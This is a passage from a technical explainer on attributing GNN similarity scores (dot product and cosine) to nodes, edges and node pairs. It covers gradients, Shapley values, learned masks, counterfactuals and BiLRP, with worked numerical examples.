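When the two nodes share neighbours, fixing one node's embedding ignores a shared neighbour's effect on that embedding. For a dot product, we can correct this by computing the scores twice, once with each embedding fixed, and averaging them. For an encoder without biases, the average equals integrated gradients with both embeddings varying. Adding a link between b and x, as before, moves b's embedding to (2, 0) and raises the dot product to 2. Node x then gets 0.667 with b fixed and 1 with a fixed, so its average is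 0.833. Removing x would lower the dot product by more, 1.333, because removal counts the whole of every product x takes part in, while the average splits each product between the two nodes involved.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method on three encoders, two for images and one for heart recordings, but not on GNNs. Replacing the highest-scoring inputs with baseline values moved the embedding much further than replacing random inputs, and the shift was largest when integrated gradients supplied the scores. When encoders were trained on different tasks with the same handwritten digits, the correlations between their importance maps were only 0.31 to 0.44, so one encoder's map does not reliably predict another's.

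### Why cosine is awkward

Multiplying an embedding by a positive number λ does not change its cosine with anything:

$$\cos(\lambda z_i, z_j) = \cos(z_i, z_j).$$

The left side is therefore constant in λ, and its derivative is zero. At λ = 1, the chain rule gives that derivative as $z_i^\top \nabla_{z_i}\cos$, so the gradient of the cosine is at right angles to the embedding. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, state the result in a form equivalent to

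$$\nabla_{z_i} \cos = \frac{1}{\lVert z_i \rVert}\left(\frac{z_j}{\lVert z_j \rVert} - \cos\theta\,\frac{z_i}{\lVert z_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \lVert \nabla_{z_i} \cos \rVert = \frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert z_i\rVert},$$

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. The gradient of the dot product, by contrast, is just $z_j$, which has no need to be at right angles to $z_i$.

To get from embeddings to nodes, take a ReLU encoder without biases and hold $z_j$ fixed. Multiplying all input features by λ multiplies $z_i$ by λ. Differentiating that relation gives $\sum_p J_p x_p = z_i$, where the matrix $J_p$ holds the slopes of $z_i$ with respect to the features of node p. The gradient-times-input scores therefore add up to

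$$\sum_p x_p^\top \nabla_{x_p} s = (\nabla_{z_i} s)^\top \sum_p J_p x_p = (\nabla_{z_i} s)^\top z_i.$$

The right-hand side equals the score $z_j^\top z_i$ for the dot product and zero for the cosine, whatever the cosine score is. With biases, neither equality holds exactly.

In the example, the gradient of the cosine at a is (0.354, −0.354). Node x gets 0.118, y gets −0.118, and a and z get 0. The signs are right, since x turns a towards b and y turns it away. But the scores add up to zero rather than to the cosine of 0.707, and they would also add up to zero if the cosine were 0.2 or 0.95. They can therefore show which nodes raise or lower the similarity, but not why the two embeddings are as similar as they are.

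A second problem is that the size of the gradient is proportional to sin θ, which is 0.87 at a cosine of 0.5 but only 0.14 at a cosine of 0.99. The pairs at the top of a list of search results, which people are most likely to ask about, therefore tend to have the smallest gradients. Gradients also shrink as embeddings get longer. Draganov and colleagues found that training on cosine-based objectives lengthens embeddings, because each update is at right angles to the embedding and so can only increase its length. In their image models, inputs unlike the training data had shorter embeddings. Raw cosine gradients therefore cannot be compared across pairs of nodes.

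Integrated gradients does not help if the baseline is zero features. The cosine has k = 0, outside the range that Hesse and colleagues allow, and the integral has no finite value. Close to the baseline the embedding is tiny, so small changes can greatly alter its direction. A numerical approximation still returns an answer because it uses a finite number of points. If it evaluates the gradient at the end of each step, node x gets 0.42 with 20 steps and 0.74 with 300, and y gets the same values with a minus sign. The two scores sum to zero both times, so a completeness check would pass if it took the baseline score to be 0.707, the value everywhere else on the line.

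Starting from an empty graph avoids this, because node a keeps its own features and its embedding never reaches zero. As the weights of the three edges grow from 0 to 1, a's embedding moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) without changing direction. Integrated gradients gives +0.163 for the edge to x, −0.163 for the edge to y and 0 for the edge to z. These attributions add up to zero because the empty graph already scores 0.707, the same as the full graph. Zero is the correct total for the edges here, but it will disappoint a reader who expects the attributions to explain the 0.707.

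Borile and colleagues measured how much the choice of similarity score affects integrated gradients. They trained GNNs to predict links in synthetic graphs where the reason for each link is known. In one type of graph, nodes link mainly within their own group, and in the other, links tend to complete triangles. They counted an edge as highlighted if integrated gradients gave it a score above zero, then measured the share of important edges highlighted (sensitivity) and the share of unimportant edges left out (specificity). Both measures were drastically lower for a model with a cosine decoder than for an otherwise identical model that used a dot product followed by a sigmoid. They show this drop as distributions over many predicted links, without a single figure.

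The derivation above supports their explanation, normalisation, but the cutoff may also contribute. Cosine scores tend to balance around zero, so even if every edge within a group counts as important, some of those edges are likely to score below the cutoff.

One way to avoid the problem is to normalise only the partner's embedding. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* lists such half-normalised scores alongside the dot product and the cosine. Dividing the dot product by $\lVert z_j \rVert$ alone gives $\lVert z_i \rVert \cos\theta$. For a fixed query i, this ranks partners in the same order as the cosine, and the nodes' gradient-times-input scores add up to the half-normalised score. In the example, b has length 1, so the node scores are again 0.5, 0.333, 0 and 0.167. However, y gets 0 although removing it would raise the cosine. Half-normalised scores are therefore better for explaining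 where a high similarity comes from, while cosine gradients are better for finding nodes that make the embeddings less similar.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are nodes, and v(T) is the similarity score when only the nodes in the set T are present. With n players, node p gets

$$\phi(p) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{p\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{p\}) - v(T)\big].$$

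This is the average change in v when p joins, taken over all possible orders in which the nodes could arrive. The values are complete, and for a given v they are the only ones that also satisfy three other conditions: a player that never changes v gets zero, interchangeable players get equal values, and the values for a sum of games are the sums of the values for each game. These conditions don't determine which v to use, so deleting nodes and zeroing their features still give different values.

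Shapley values solve the problem of duplicate neighbours by averaging over the orders in which nodes are added. In a model that averages over whichever neighbours are present, the cosine with b is 0.707 without the identical neighbours x and w, and 0.949 with either or both. Adding x raises the cosine by 0.242 in the half of the orders where x comes before w, and doesn't change it in the other half, so x and w each have a Shapley value of 0.121.

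Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is smaller all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. For a dot product between linear encoders and a baseline of zero, the two methods agree, because both split each product of two different nodes equally between them.

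For the cosine in the small graph, the two methods nearly agree:

| Score and method | a's own features | x | y | z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, all three methods | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Cosine, gradient times input on features | 0 | 0.118 | −0.118 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine, integrated gradients on edges | not scored | 0.163 | −0.163 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine, Shapley values of the three neighbours | not scored | 0.154 | −0.156 | 0.002 | 0 |

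The rows for the dot product and for gradient times input hold b fixed. The 0.002 for z reflects a real effect. Node z doesn't change the direction of a when x and y are both absent or both present, but it lengthens a, which weakens the effect of x or y when only one of them is present. It weakens the negative effect of y slightly more than the positive effect of x.

The difficulty is cost, since every extra node doubles the number of subsets. Duval and Malliaros designed GraphSVX to estimate Shapley values for a GNN from a sample of subsets, in four steps:

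1. Keep only the nodes in the explained node's receptive field. All others have a Shapley value of zero.
2. Draw subsets of these nodes and of the explained node's features, starting with subsets that contain nearly all or almost none of them, which are the most informative about individual effects.
3. Run the model on each subset. GraphSVX cuts the links of excluded nodes and sets excluded features to their average in the data set. If a distant node loses its connection to the explained node, the method restores a shortest path and gives the nodes along it average features, so that only the distant node's own information gets through.
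4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which nodes and features were present. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

Sampling nodes and features separately reduces the number of possible subsets from $2^{B+D}$ to $2^B + 2^D$ for B features and D nodes. The proof that the coefficients are Shapley values assumes a linear model and independent features, but cosine similarity is not linear. Step 1 is also slightly inexact for a GCN, because its link counts depend on nodes just outside the receptive field. Duval and Malliaros developed the method for classification. For similarity, the relevant nodes are those in either compared node's receptive field, and the relevant features are those of both compared nodes.

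### Exact Shapley values and the readout

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid sampling altogether for many graphs. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, keeps all edges and replaces the features of absent nodes with the average over the graph. It works with interactions, which measure what a set of nodes contributes jointly beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets:

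$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For the duplicates x and w, the interaction is 0.949 − 0.949 − 0.949 + 0.707 = −0.242, and the negative value indicates redundancy. If every interaction is split equally among its members, a node's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. For x, this is 0.242 − 0.121 = 0.121, the same as before.

The method needs fewer runs because receptive fields are limited. If the model pools all node embeddings by a sum or mean and applies a linear output layer, the interaction among a set of nodes is exactly zero unless they all lie within a single receptive field. The method therefore needs only one run for each set that does. For a molecule with 30 atoms, that meant 7,693 runs instead of about a billion. The reduction shrinks as receptive fields grow. On a set of molecules tested for causing mutations, it was roughly a factor of 100,000 with one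 layer but only 100 with three. For densely connected graphs and deep models, the exact calculation can still be infeasible.

Muschalik and colleagues study classification and regression, not similarity, but it is possible to work out when their condition on the readout holds:

- **Dot product of two graphs, one of them fixed.** The partner's embedding acts as the weights of a linear output layer, so the condition holds and the cost is the same as for any other linear output.
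- **Dot product of two graphs, both varying.** The score is no longer linear, but it is linear in each graph separately. The joint interaction of a set of nodes S in one graph and T in the other is the dot product of two vectors, the interaction of S in the first embedding and that of T in the second. It is therefore enough to run each graph on its own subsets.
- **Cosine of two graphs.** The condition fails. The length of the pooled embedding depends on every node at once, so atoms at opposite ends of a molecule can interact.

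Muschalik and colleagues also observed interactions between nodes that shared no receptive field when they replaced the linear readout with a small neural network. They warn that many methods based on Shapley values assume such interactions are negligible.

Computing Shapley values for the cosine adds more arithmetic than model computation. Under sum or mean pooling, the embedding of a masked graph is the sum or mean of its masked node embeddings, each of which depends only on its own receptive field. Once these node embeddings are stored, computing the cosine for any subset takes a few additions and a division. Exact Shapley values still require evaluating all subsets, but sampling a very large number of them takes little computation.

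Shapley values are easier to compute for the similarity between two nodes in one graph, because there is no pooling. Suppose each node has 12 nodes in its receptive field and they share four. The score then depends on 20 nodes, which have about a million subsets. But each embedding depends on only 12 of them, so 4,096 runs per embedding, or 8,192 in all, are enough to compute the score for every subset. This works for both the dot product and the cosine, since they depend only on the two embeddings. For the cosine, average features are a safer baseline than zeros.

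### Decomposing the network itself

*GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) scores edges by multiplying out the model's formula instead of probing the model with altered inputs. It writes the output of a ReLU network as a sum of products, each containing some edges, a node feature and fixed weights, and splits each product equally among its variable factors. For example, if the output contains the term $10\,A_{11}A_{12}A_{23}$ and all three edges exist, each edge gets 10/3, because removing any one of them would make the term zero. An edge's score is the sum of its shares over all terms. The equal split gives each factor its Shapley value for that product taken on its own.

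To handle the nonlinearity, GOAt records each neuron's ratio of output to input, which for ReLU is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and treats this ratio as one more factor in the product. The ratio's share must then go to the inputs that determined it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact contributions are not straightforward to determine, so they divide the share equally among all the edges and non-zero features that could have affected the neuron. Biases can activate neurons even without input, so the method subtracts that part. The result is complete, but the equal division is a convention that does not measure what activated the neuron.

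GOAt extends to a dot product because multiplying two sums of products gives another sum of products. In the experiments, Lu and colleagues treat node features as constants, so all credit goes to edges. In the small graph, the edge to x then receives its full 0.333, while a's own 0.5 is left unassigned because no edge carries it. A cosine also divides by the vectors' lengths, and the result is not a sum of products, so one would have to treat the lengths as constants.

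Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, change the model instead of the explanation. They replace the usual layers with a transform that responds strongly only when its input points in the same direction as its weights. For a weight vector ŵ of length one, the output is

$$\lVert x \rVert\,\lvert\cos(x, \hat{w})\rvert^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x,\hat{w})\big),$$

where a larger B demands closer alignment. This output equals a weight vector times x, with weights $\lvert\cos(x,\hat{w})\rvert^{B-1}\hat{w}$ that depend on x. The same holds for a whole network of such layers, provided it combines neighbours by summation. Every node embedding is then a matrix times the input features, $z_i = \sum_p W_{ip}\,x_p$, and one forward and one backward pass give the contribution of each feature of each node to an output. With a fixed partner, node p contributes $z_j^\top W_{ip}\,x_p$ to the dot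 product, and the contributions add up exactly.

The method can't explain an existing GNN, since the model has to be built and trained this way. Groß and colleagues report small losses in accuracy and tested it only on classification.

The contributions in an exact decomposition add up to the output, but they don't necessarily show how removing a feature would change it. For example, a single transform with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (1, 1) outputs 0.707. The decomposition gives 0.707 to the first feature and 0 to the second, yet removing the second feature would raise the output to 1, because the input would then line up with the weights. Gradient times input gives 1.061 and −0.354, which also add up to 0.707 but show that the second feature lowers the output, much as node y lowers the cosine in the small graph.

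## Learned masks and counterfactual subgraphs

The methods described so far give every node or edge a share of the score. Another family looks for a small part of the graph that produces the model's output on its own. There are too many subgraphs to try each one, so these methods learn a mask, usually over the edges, by gradient descent. Researchers designed most of them for classifiers, and adapting them to a similarity score in the obvious way can fail completely.

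### How GNNExplainer learns a mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They look for the subgraph $G_S$, up to a size limit, that maximises

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S),$$

where Y is the predicted label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained model doesn't change, so H(Y) is a constant. The aim is therefore to find a small subgraph from which the model still predicts with little uncertainty.

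Getting from this aim to something computable takes three approximations. The method first replaces each yes-or-no choice of an edge with a fractional weight, which it treats as an independent probability that the edge is present. It then runs the model once on the average graph instead of averaging the output over many sampled graphs. That swap has a mathematical justification only if the loss is convex, which it isn't for neural networks, and Ying and colleagues defend it on the grounds that it works in experiments. Finally, cross-entropy replaces entropy, so the mask has to support the label y that the model predicted, not just any confident prediction. He and Mishne write the objective that most software uses as

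$$\min_\Omega \; -\log P(Y = y \mid A \odot \Omega) \;+\; \alpha \sum_e \omega_e \;+\; \beta H(\Omega).$$

Here $A \odot \Omega$ is the adjacency matrix with each edge e multiplied by its weight $\omega_e$, and $H(\Omega)$ is the average of $-\omega_e \log \omega_e - (1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)$ over all edges. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes the general loop behind masks of this kind, which for GNNExplainer runs as follows:

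1. Give every edge a random starting weight, about 0.5 on average.
2. Multiply the edges by their weights, run the model and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to the mask and move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often about a hundred times.
5. Keep the k edges with the highest weights, or all edges above a threshold.

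The size penalty pushes every weight down with the same gradient α, so an edge is kept only if it improves the first term by more than α. The entropy penalty pushes weights away from 0.5, where its gradient is zero. According to He and Mishne, the first gradient descent step therefore tends to determine whether a weight moves towards 0 or 1, and the entropy penalty then speeds up that movement.

GNNExplainer can also learn a feature mask, but all nodes share it, so in a citation network the mask can highlight a word but not a particular paper. For link prediction, GNNExplainer learns separate masks for the two end nodes, an approach that would also suit similarity scores.

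To test GNNExplainer, Ying and colleagues attached 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes to a random graph and trained a GNN to recognise each node's position in a house. The edges of the house serve as the correct explanation. Across four data sets of this type, GNNExplainer beat gradient and attention baselines by 17.1% on average.

### One network for many masks

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train a single small network, PGExplainer, that produces masks for many inputs. To explain the prediction for node v, it scores the edge between p and q from three embeddings:

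$$\omega_{pq} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_p;\, z_q;\, z_v]\big),$$

where MLP is an ordinary feed-forward network and the brackets join the vectors end to end. During training, the edge's weight in the mask is

$$\hat e_{pq} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{pq}}{\tau}\right),$$

with σ the sigmoid function and ε a random number between 0 and 1. As the temperature τ approaches 0, the weight becomes either 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is $\sigma(\omega_{pq})$. The formula lets the network train on nearly discrete subgraphs while still supplying gradients.

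On benchmarks with planted motifs, Luo and colleagues report accuracy gains over the best earlier method of up to 13.0% for node classification and 24.7% for graph classification. They also report that PGExplainer explains new inputs up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, excluding the time to train the explainer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, timed both methods on one classification task on a protein data set. GNNExplainer took about 20,000 seconds, while PGExplainer took 7,100 seconds to train and 430 to produce its explanations. Because the explainer is trained only once, a search tool explaining thousands of pairs would benefit more than a researcher with ten. To explain pairs, PGExplainer would need the embeddings of both compared nodes as inputs in place of $z_v$.

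The two methods also minimize different losses. GNNExplainer's loss keeps falling as the probability of the predicted label rises towards 1. PGExplainer's loss compares the model's full output before and after masking, and is lowest when the two match. If the model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.7, a subgraph that raises this to 0.9 has a lower GNNExplainer loss than one that keeps it at 0.7, but a higher PGExplainer loss.

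### Preserving a similarity score or maximising it

For a confident classifier this difference hardly matters, because a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. A cosine of 0.707 does. A similarity score s also has no label to put into a cross-entropy, so the first term of the loss has to change, and there are two natural candidates:

$$L_{\text{preserve}} = \big(s(A \odot \Omega) - s(A)\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{maximise}} = -\,s(A \odot \Omega).$$

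With the first loss, the mask shows which edges are enough to reproduce the score. With the second, it shows which edges raise the score. Reversing the sign of the second gives a mask that minimises the score. In the five-node graph, with the divisor fixed at 3 and a very small size penalty, the best masks for the similarity of a and b keep these edges:

| Aim | Dot product: edges kept | Dot product reached | Cosine: edges kept | Cosine reached |
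|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | to x and z | 1 | none | 0.707 |
| Maximise | to x and z | 1 | to x | 0.857 |
| Minimise | none | 0.5 | to y | 0.514 |

For the dot product, preserving the score and maximising it give the same mask because no edge lowers the score. They give different masks for the cosine, and the mask that preserves the score is empty because the effects of x and y cancel, the same problem as in the first section.

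The size penalty can also remove nodes that contribute to the score. The edges to x and z raise the dot product by 1/3 and 1/6, so setting α to 0.2 removes z from the maximising mask. Cosine gradients become very small for nearly identical pairs, so an α that works for a pair with similarity 0.5 may delete every edge for a pair with similarity 0.99.

### When the best subgraph is empty

A worse problem with maximising the cosine is that removing edges can make two nodes more alike. Nodes x and b have the same features, (1, 0). The edge from a moves x's embedding to (1.5, 0.5), so the cosine of x and b is 0.949. Without that edge, both embeddings are (1, 0) and the cosine is 1, its maximum, so the best mask is empty.

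This is arguably fair for x and b, since the edge lowers their similarity. But the mask would also be empty for any two nodes with identical features, even if they shared fifty neighbours that kept their embeddings close together. In a graph without node features, where every node starts with the same constant vector, the mask would be empty for every pair, because without edges all nodes have the same embedding and a cosine of 1 with each other (unless the embedding is zero). Masking features as well doesn't help if the network has biases, because two isolated nodes with all their features masked get the same embedding from the biases alone.

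The usual penalties do not prevent this. The size penalty is smallest for the empty graph, and a budget penalty that Luo and colleagues propose is zero for any subgraph smaller than the budget. One could still keep the top k edges, but their order would reflect small differences between weights that were all shrinking to zero. Real graphs show signs of the same effect. When Daza and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to cosine similarity, keeping only the edges with low mask weights often raised the score too.

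The dot product avoids the problem for x and b, whose score falls from 1.5 to 1 without the edge. In a graph without features, freezing the partner's embedding helps, because the stripped node then has to match a fixed target instead of another stripped node. The preserving loss rules out a score that is too high but brings back the problem of effects that cancel.

### Masks mostly follow the sign of the gradient

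He and Mishne worked out what GNNExplainer computes in simple models and found that the result is often little more than the sign of a gradient. Their analysis assumes a two-class classifier and a GNN that has no biases and sums the messages from each node's neighbours.

With one linear layer, the output is the sum of each neighbour's gradient times input. The predicted class is therefore most probable when the mask is 1 where gradient times input is positive and 0 where it is negative. The dot product of a and b is also a sum of this kind when b is held fixed, so the maximising mask in the table keeps x and z.

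For deeper networks, they prove a weaker result about one edge at a time. With the other weights fixed, the best weight for an edge is 1 if the output rises throughout as that weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the output falls throughout. The proof needs only this consistent rise or fall, so the result also holds for a mask that maximises a dot product or a cosine. It does not hold for a mask that preserves the score, because the direction in which the objective moves a weight reverses once the score passes its original value.

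The restriction to one edge at a time matters for the cosine. In the small graph, the edge to z has no effect on the cosine while the edges to x and y have equal weights. As gradient descent raises the weight of the edge to x and lowers that of the edge to y, a's embedding turns towards b's, and the edge to z starts to turn it back. The gradient for the edge to z becomes negative, and its weight ends up at 0.

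He and Mishne first tested the theory on graphs of 2,000 nodes, with 10 red nodes, 10 blue nodes and the rest grey. A one-layer linear GNN learned to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with those from a rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is above a small threshold and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of masks was 0.998. On a harder task, in which a four-layer network predicted the distance to the nearest infected node, the similarity was 0.847.

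They also checked how often an edge's gradient keeps its sign as the edge's weight goes from 1 to 0, using three common architectures with one to five layers. In node classification, only a small percentage of gradients changed sign. In graph classification, almost all did, so the theorem's condition rarely held there, although the masks still resembled the simple rule. Masks for the similarity of whole graphs may therefore be harder to predict from gradients than masks for the similarity of two nodes.

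If a message crosses the same undirected edge in both layers of a linear network, its term in the output contains $\omega^2$, where $\omega$ is the edge's weight. At $\omega = 1$ the slope of $\omega^2$ is 2, but removing the edge changes it by only 1, so the gradient overstates the effect. He and Mishne give each edge a separate weight in each layer, which makes the output of a linear network linear in each weight. An edge's gradient in one layer then equals the effect of removing it from that layer alone, and the contributions within a layer add up to the output. The same holds for a dot product with a frozen partner, which acts as one more linear layer, but not for a cosine. With ReLU, the result holds only on average, and only if every unit is active independently with the same probability. In the infection experiment, gradients and removal still agreed closely in every layer.

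The main consequence for similarity is that a mask cannot distinguish nodes that lower the score from nodes that don't affect it. In the coloured graphs, when the model predicted "red", blue neighbours counted against the prediction and grey ones didn't matter, yet the mask gave both a weight of about 0. The gradient lowered the weights of the blue edges, and the size penalty lowered those of the grey ones. In the small graph, the mask that maximises the cosine likewise gives 0 to both y and z.

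He and Mishne recover the difference by learning a second mask for the opposite class and subtracting it from the first. The result had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. For a similarity score, the second mask would minimise the score. Subtracting the two cosine masks in the table gives +1 for x, −1 for y and 0 for z, which are the correct signs. But the subtraction loses the sizes, and the method needs two full optimisations to produce less information than one backward pass.

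### Explaining embeddings without labels

Some mask methods avoid labels by explaining the embedding itself. One is TAGE (task-agnostic GNN explainer), by Xie and colleagues. It trains a network much like PGExplainer's, with an extra input p that has one entry per embedding dimension and marks the dimensions to explain. Training uses random values of p and teaches the network to produce masks for which, on the marked dimensions, the masked graph's embedding matches the original graph's embedding better than it matches other graphs' embeddings. After training, setting p to 1 in one dimension and 0 elsewhere explains that dimension. To explain a classifier that uses the embedding, TAGE sets p to the positive part of the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the embedding.

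Xie and colleagues removed the highlighted edges and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On four molecule tasks, the average drop was 0.19 to 0.60 with one TAGE explainer for all four, and 0.18 to 0.47 with a separate PGExplainer for each. The drop varied widely between molecules, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.32 for TAGE. For a protein data set with 121 tasks, they estimated that TAGE would take 0.83 days in total, PGExplainer 10.7 and GNNExplainer 28. All of these tests used classification tasks. For explanations of single dimensions, they gave only example pictures as evidence. Daza and colleagues note that nobody had tested TAGE on similarity.

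Explaining dimension 17 doesn't show why two nodes are similar, since many dimensions contribute to the score. But p could carry information about the partner. The gradient of the dot product with respect to $z_i$ is $z_j$, so p would be the positive part of the partner's embedding. For a and b, this gives (1, 0), and TAGE would look for edges that preserve a's first coordinate, which equals the dot product of a and b. In general, though, p would ignore dimensions in which both embeddings are negative, even though these dimensions add to the dot product.

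Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning*, explain the embedding Z of a whole graph G. Their method, USIB, looks for the subgraph S that maximises

$$I(Z; S) - \beta\, I(G; S),$$

where I is mutual information. The first term rewards subgraphs that carry information about the embedding. On its own it would have a useless solution, the whole graph, which is the opposite of the empty subgraph that maximises a cosine. The second term is there to compress the explanation. In practice, one network proposes edge weights and a second learns to tell whether a subgraph and an embedding belong together, which gives an estimate of the first term.

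The estimate of the second term is weaker. It assumes that each edge is kept or dropped independently, and penalises the entropy of these choices. Keeping every edge with certainty has zero entropy, so it incurs no penalty. The penalty therefore favours definite choices more than small subgraphs, and the user sets the size of the final explanation by choosing to keep the top n edges. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that treating edges as independent ignores substructures.

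Their main test kept between 10% and 90% of the edges, embedded the resulting subgraphs and trained a classifier on the embeddings. The table shows accuracy averaged over these levels, for embeddings from InfoGraph:

| Data set | USIB | Best other method without labels | Best method with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (synthetic, planted motifs) | 92.6% | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 69.6% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
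| NCI1 (molecules) | 56.7% | 54.8% | 59.9% |
| PROTEINS | 64.5% | 63.3% | 66.3% |

USIB clearly outperforms other label-free methods only on the synthetic data, and even there its top five edges covered only 27% of the planted motif's edges. On the real data sets, its lead is 0.7 to 1.9 points, with standard deviations of about 1 to 3. USIB also highlights the same bonds in a molecule whatever the molecule is compared with, so it can explain what the embedding retains but not why two molecules are similar.

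*TACENR* (Papanikou and Pitoura, 2026) explains similarity directly. It takes the nodes most and least similar to a given node and fits a linear model that predicts their similarities from node attributes, structural features such as the number of links, and distance in the graph. For GNN embeddings, the average number of links of a node's neighbours was among the most influential features. The model's weights show which types of feature separate a node's close matches from its distant ones, but they do not highlight particular nodes.

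### Counterfactual edges

A mask that preserves the score keeps edges that are enough on their own to produce it, while a counterfactual explanation consists of edges whose removal changes it. These sets of edges can differ a lot when nodes duplicate each other. In the earlier example, where a's only neighbours are x and its copy w, the smallest subgraph that preserves the cosine with b contains only one of them, and the objective does not determine which. A counterfactual search finds both, because the cosine falls only when both edges are removed.

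UNR-Explainer (2024) applies this idea to node embeddings. It looks for a small change to the edges that alters which nodes are nearest to a given node. Papanikou and Pitoura classify it as explaining the whole embedding, and TAGE as explaining single dimensions.

The original small graph gives an example of such an explanation, with the mean recomputed after each deletion. Node a's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity is z, at 1, followed by x and y at 0.894 and b at 0.707. Deleting the edge between a and y lowers z to 0.970 and raises x to 0.976, so x becomes the nearest. Deleting the edge between a and x makes y the nearest in the same way. These two deletions are equally small counterfactuals, but deleting the edge between a and z is not a counterfactual, because z remains the nearest.

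This explains why a is closest to z rather than x or y. It does not explain a's similarity to b, which rises to 0.857 after the first deletion, although b stays far from the top of a's list of nearest nodes. To explain a particular pair, one could find the fewest deletions that remove j from i's list of nearest nodes or lower the pair's score below a chosen threshold. This would explain why a search for i returns j, and it would need the least adaptation of the label-free methods here. Some pairs have no such explanation. For example, deleting x's only edge makes x and b more similar.

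## Attributing a score to pairs of nodes, one from each side

A node score can show that x raises a's similarity to b, but not what x resembles on b's side. In the small graph this question could not arise, because b had no neighbours. Now give b one neighbour, w, with features (0, 1). (This w replaces the copy of x that had the same name earlier.) The embedding of b becomes (1, 1), the same as a's, so the dot product is 2 and the cosine is 1. A pairwise attribution divides the dot product among pairs of nodes, with one node from each side:

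| | b | w | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| y | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| z | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The totals on the right are the gradient-times-input scores when b's embedding is fixed. x, y and z have equal totals, but the pair scores show that x contributes only by matching b, y only by matching w, and z by half-matching both.

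### Why a dot product splits into pairs

For a linear model, the double sum in the first section splits the dot product into one term for each pair of nodes. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to nonlinear encoders.

Let x and x′ be the input features on the two sides, and let $\phi_m(x)$ be coordinate m of the embedding. Suppose the encoder is a ReLU network without biases, so that doubling the input doubles the embedding. Eberle and colleagues write the score s as a Taylor series around two inputs that are almost zero, εx and εx′. The constant term is the dot product of two tiny embeddings, so it vanishes. Every term that involves only one side also vanishes, because it contains the tiny embedding of the other side as a factor. Only the terms that combine a feature from each side survive. Adding them up within each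 node gives, for nodes p and q,

$$R_{pq} = x_p^\top\,\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_p\,\partial x'_q}\,x'_q = \sum_m g_m(p)\,g'_m(q).$$

This method is called Hessian times product, after the matrix of second derivatives, but the right-hand side contains only first derivatives. There, $g_m(p)$ is node p's gradient times input for coordinate m, and $g'_m(q)$ is the same for node q on the other side. In the example, x contributes (0.333, 0) to a's embedding and b contributes (1, 0) to its own, so their pair score is 0.333 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0.333.

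In a network of this kind, the gradient-times-input scores for each coordinate add up to that coordinate's value. The pair scores therefore add up to the dot product, $\sum_m \phi_m(x)\phi_m(x')$.

### BiLRP

Gradients become noisier with each layer of a deep network, which makes Hessian times product noisy too. Eberle and colleagues instead recommend BiLRP, which builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique for explaining classifiers. LRP starts at the output and works back toward the input one layer at a time. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed.

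BiLRP applies this to pairs of neurons, one from each copy of the encoder. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron j and $w_{jk}$ is its weight to neuron k in the layer above, the pair (j, j′) receives

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{j,j'} a_j a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}\;R_{kk'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma\max(0, w).$$

A pair of neurons gets relevance only if both are active and a relevant pair in the layer above responds to them.

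With γ = 0, BiLRP gives the same result as Hessian times product. A larger γ gives positive contributions more weight. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 because one input adds 3 and another subtracts 2. With γ = 0, the two inputs get 3 and −2. With γ = 1, the rule first doubles the positive contribution to 6, then scales 6 and −2 so that they sum to 1. This gives 1.5 and −0.5, which cancel less than 3 and −2 do.

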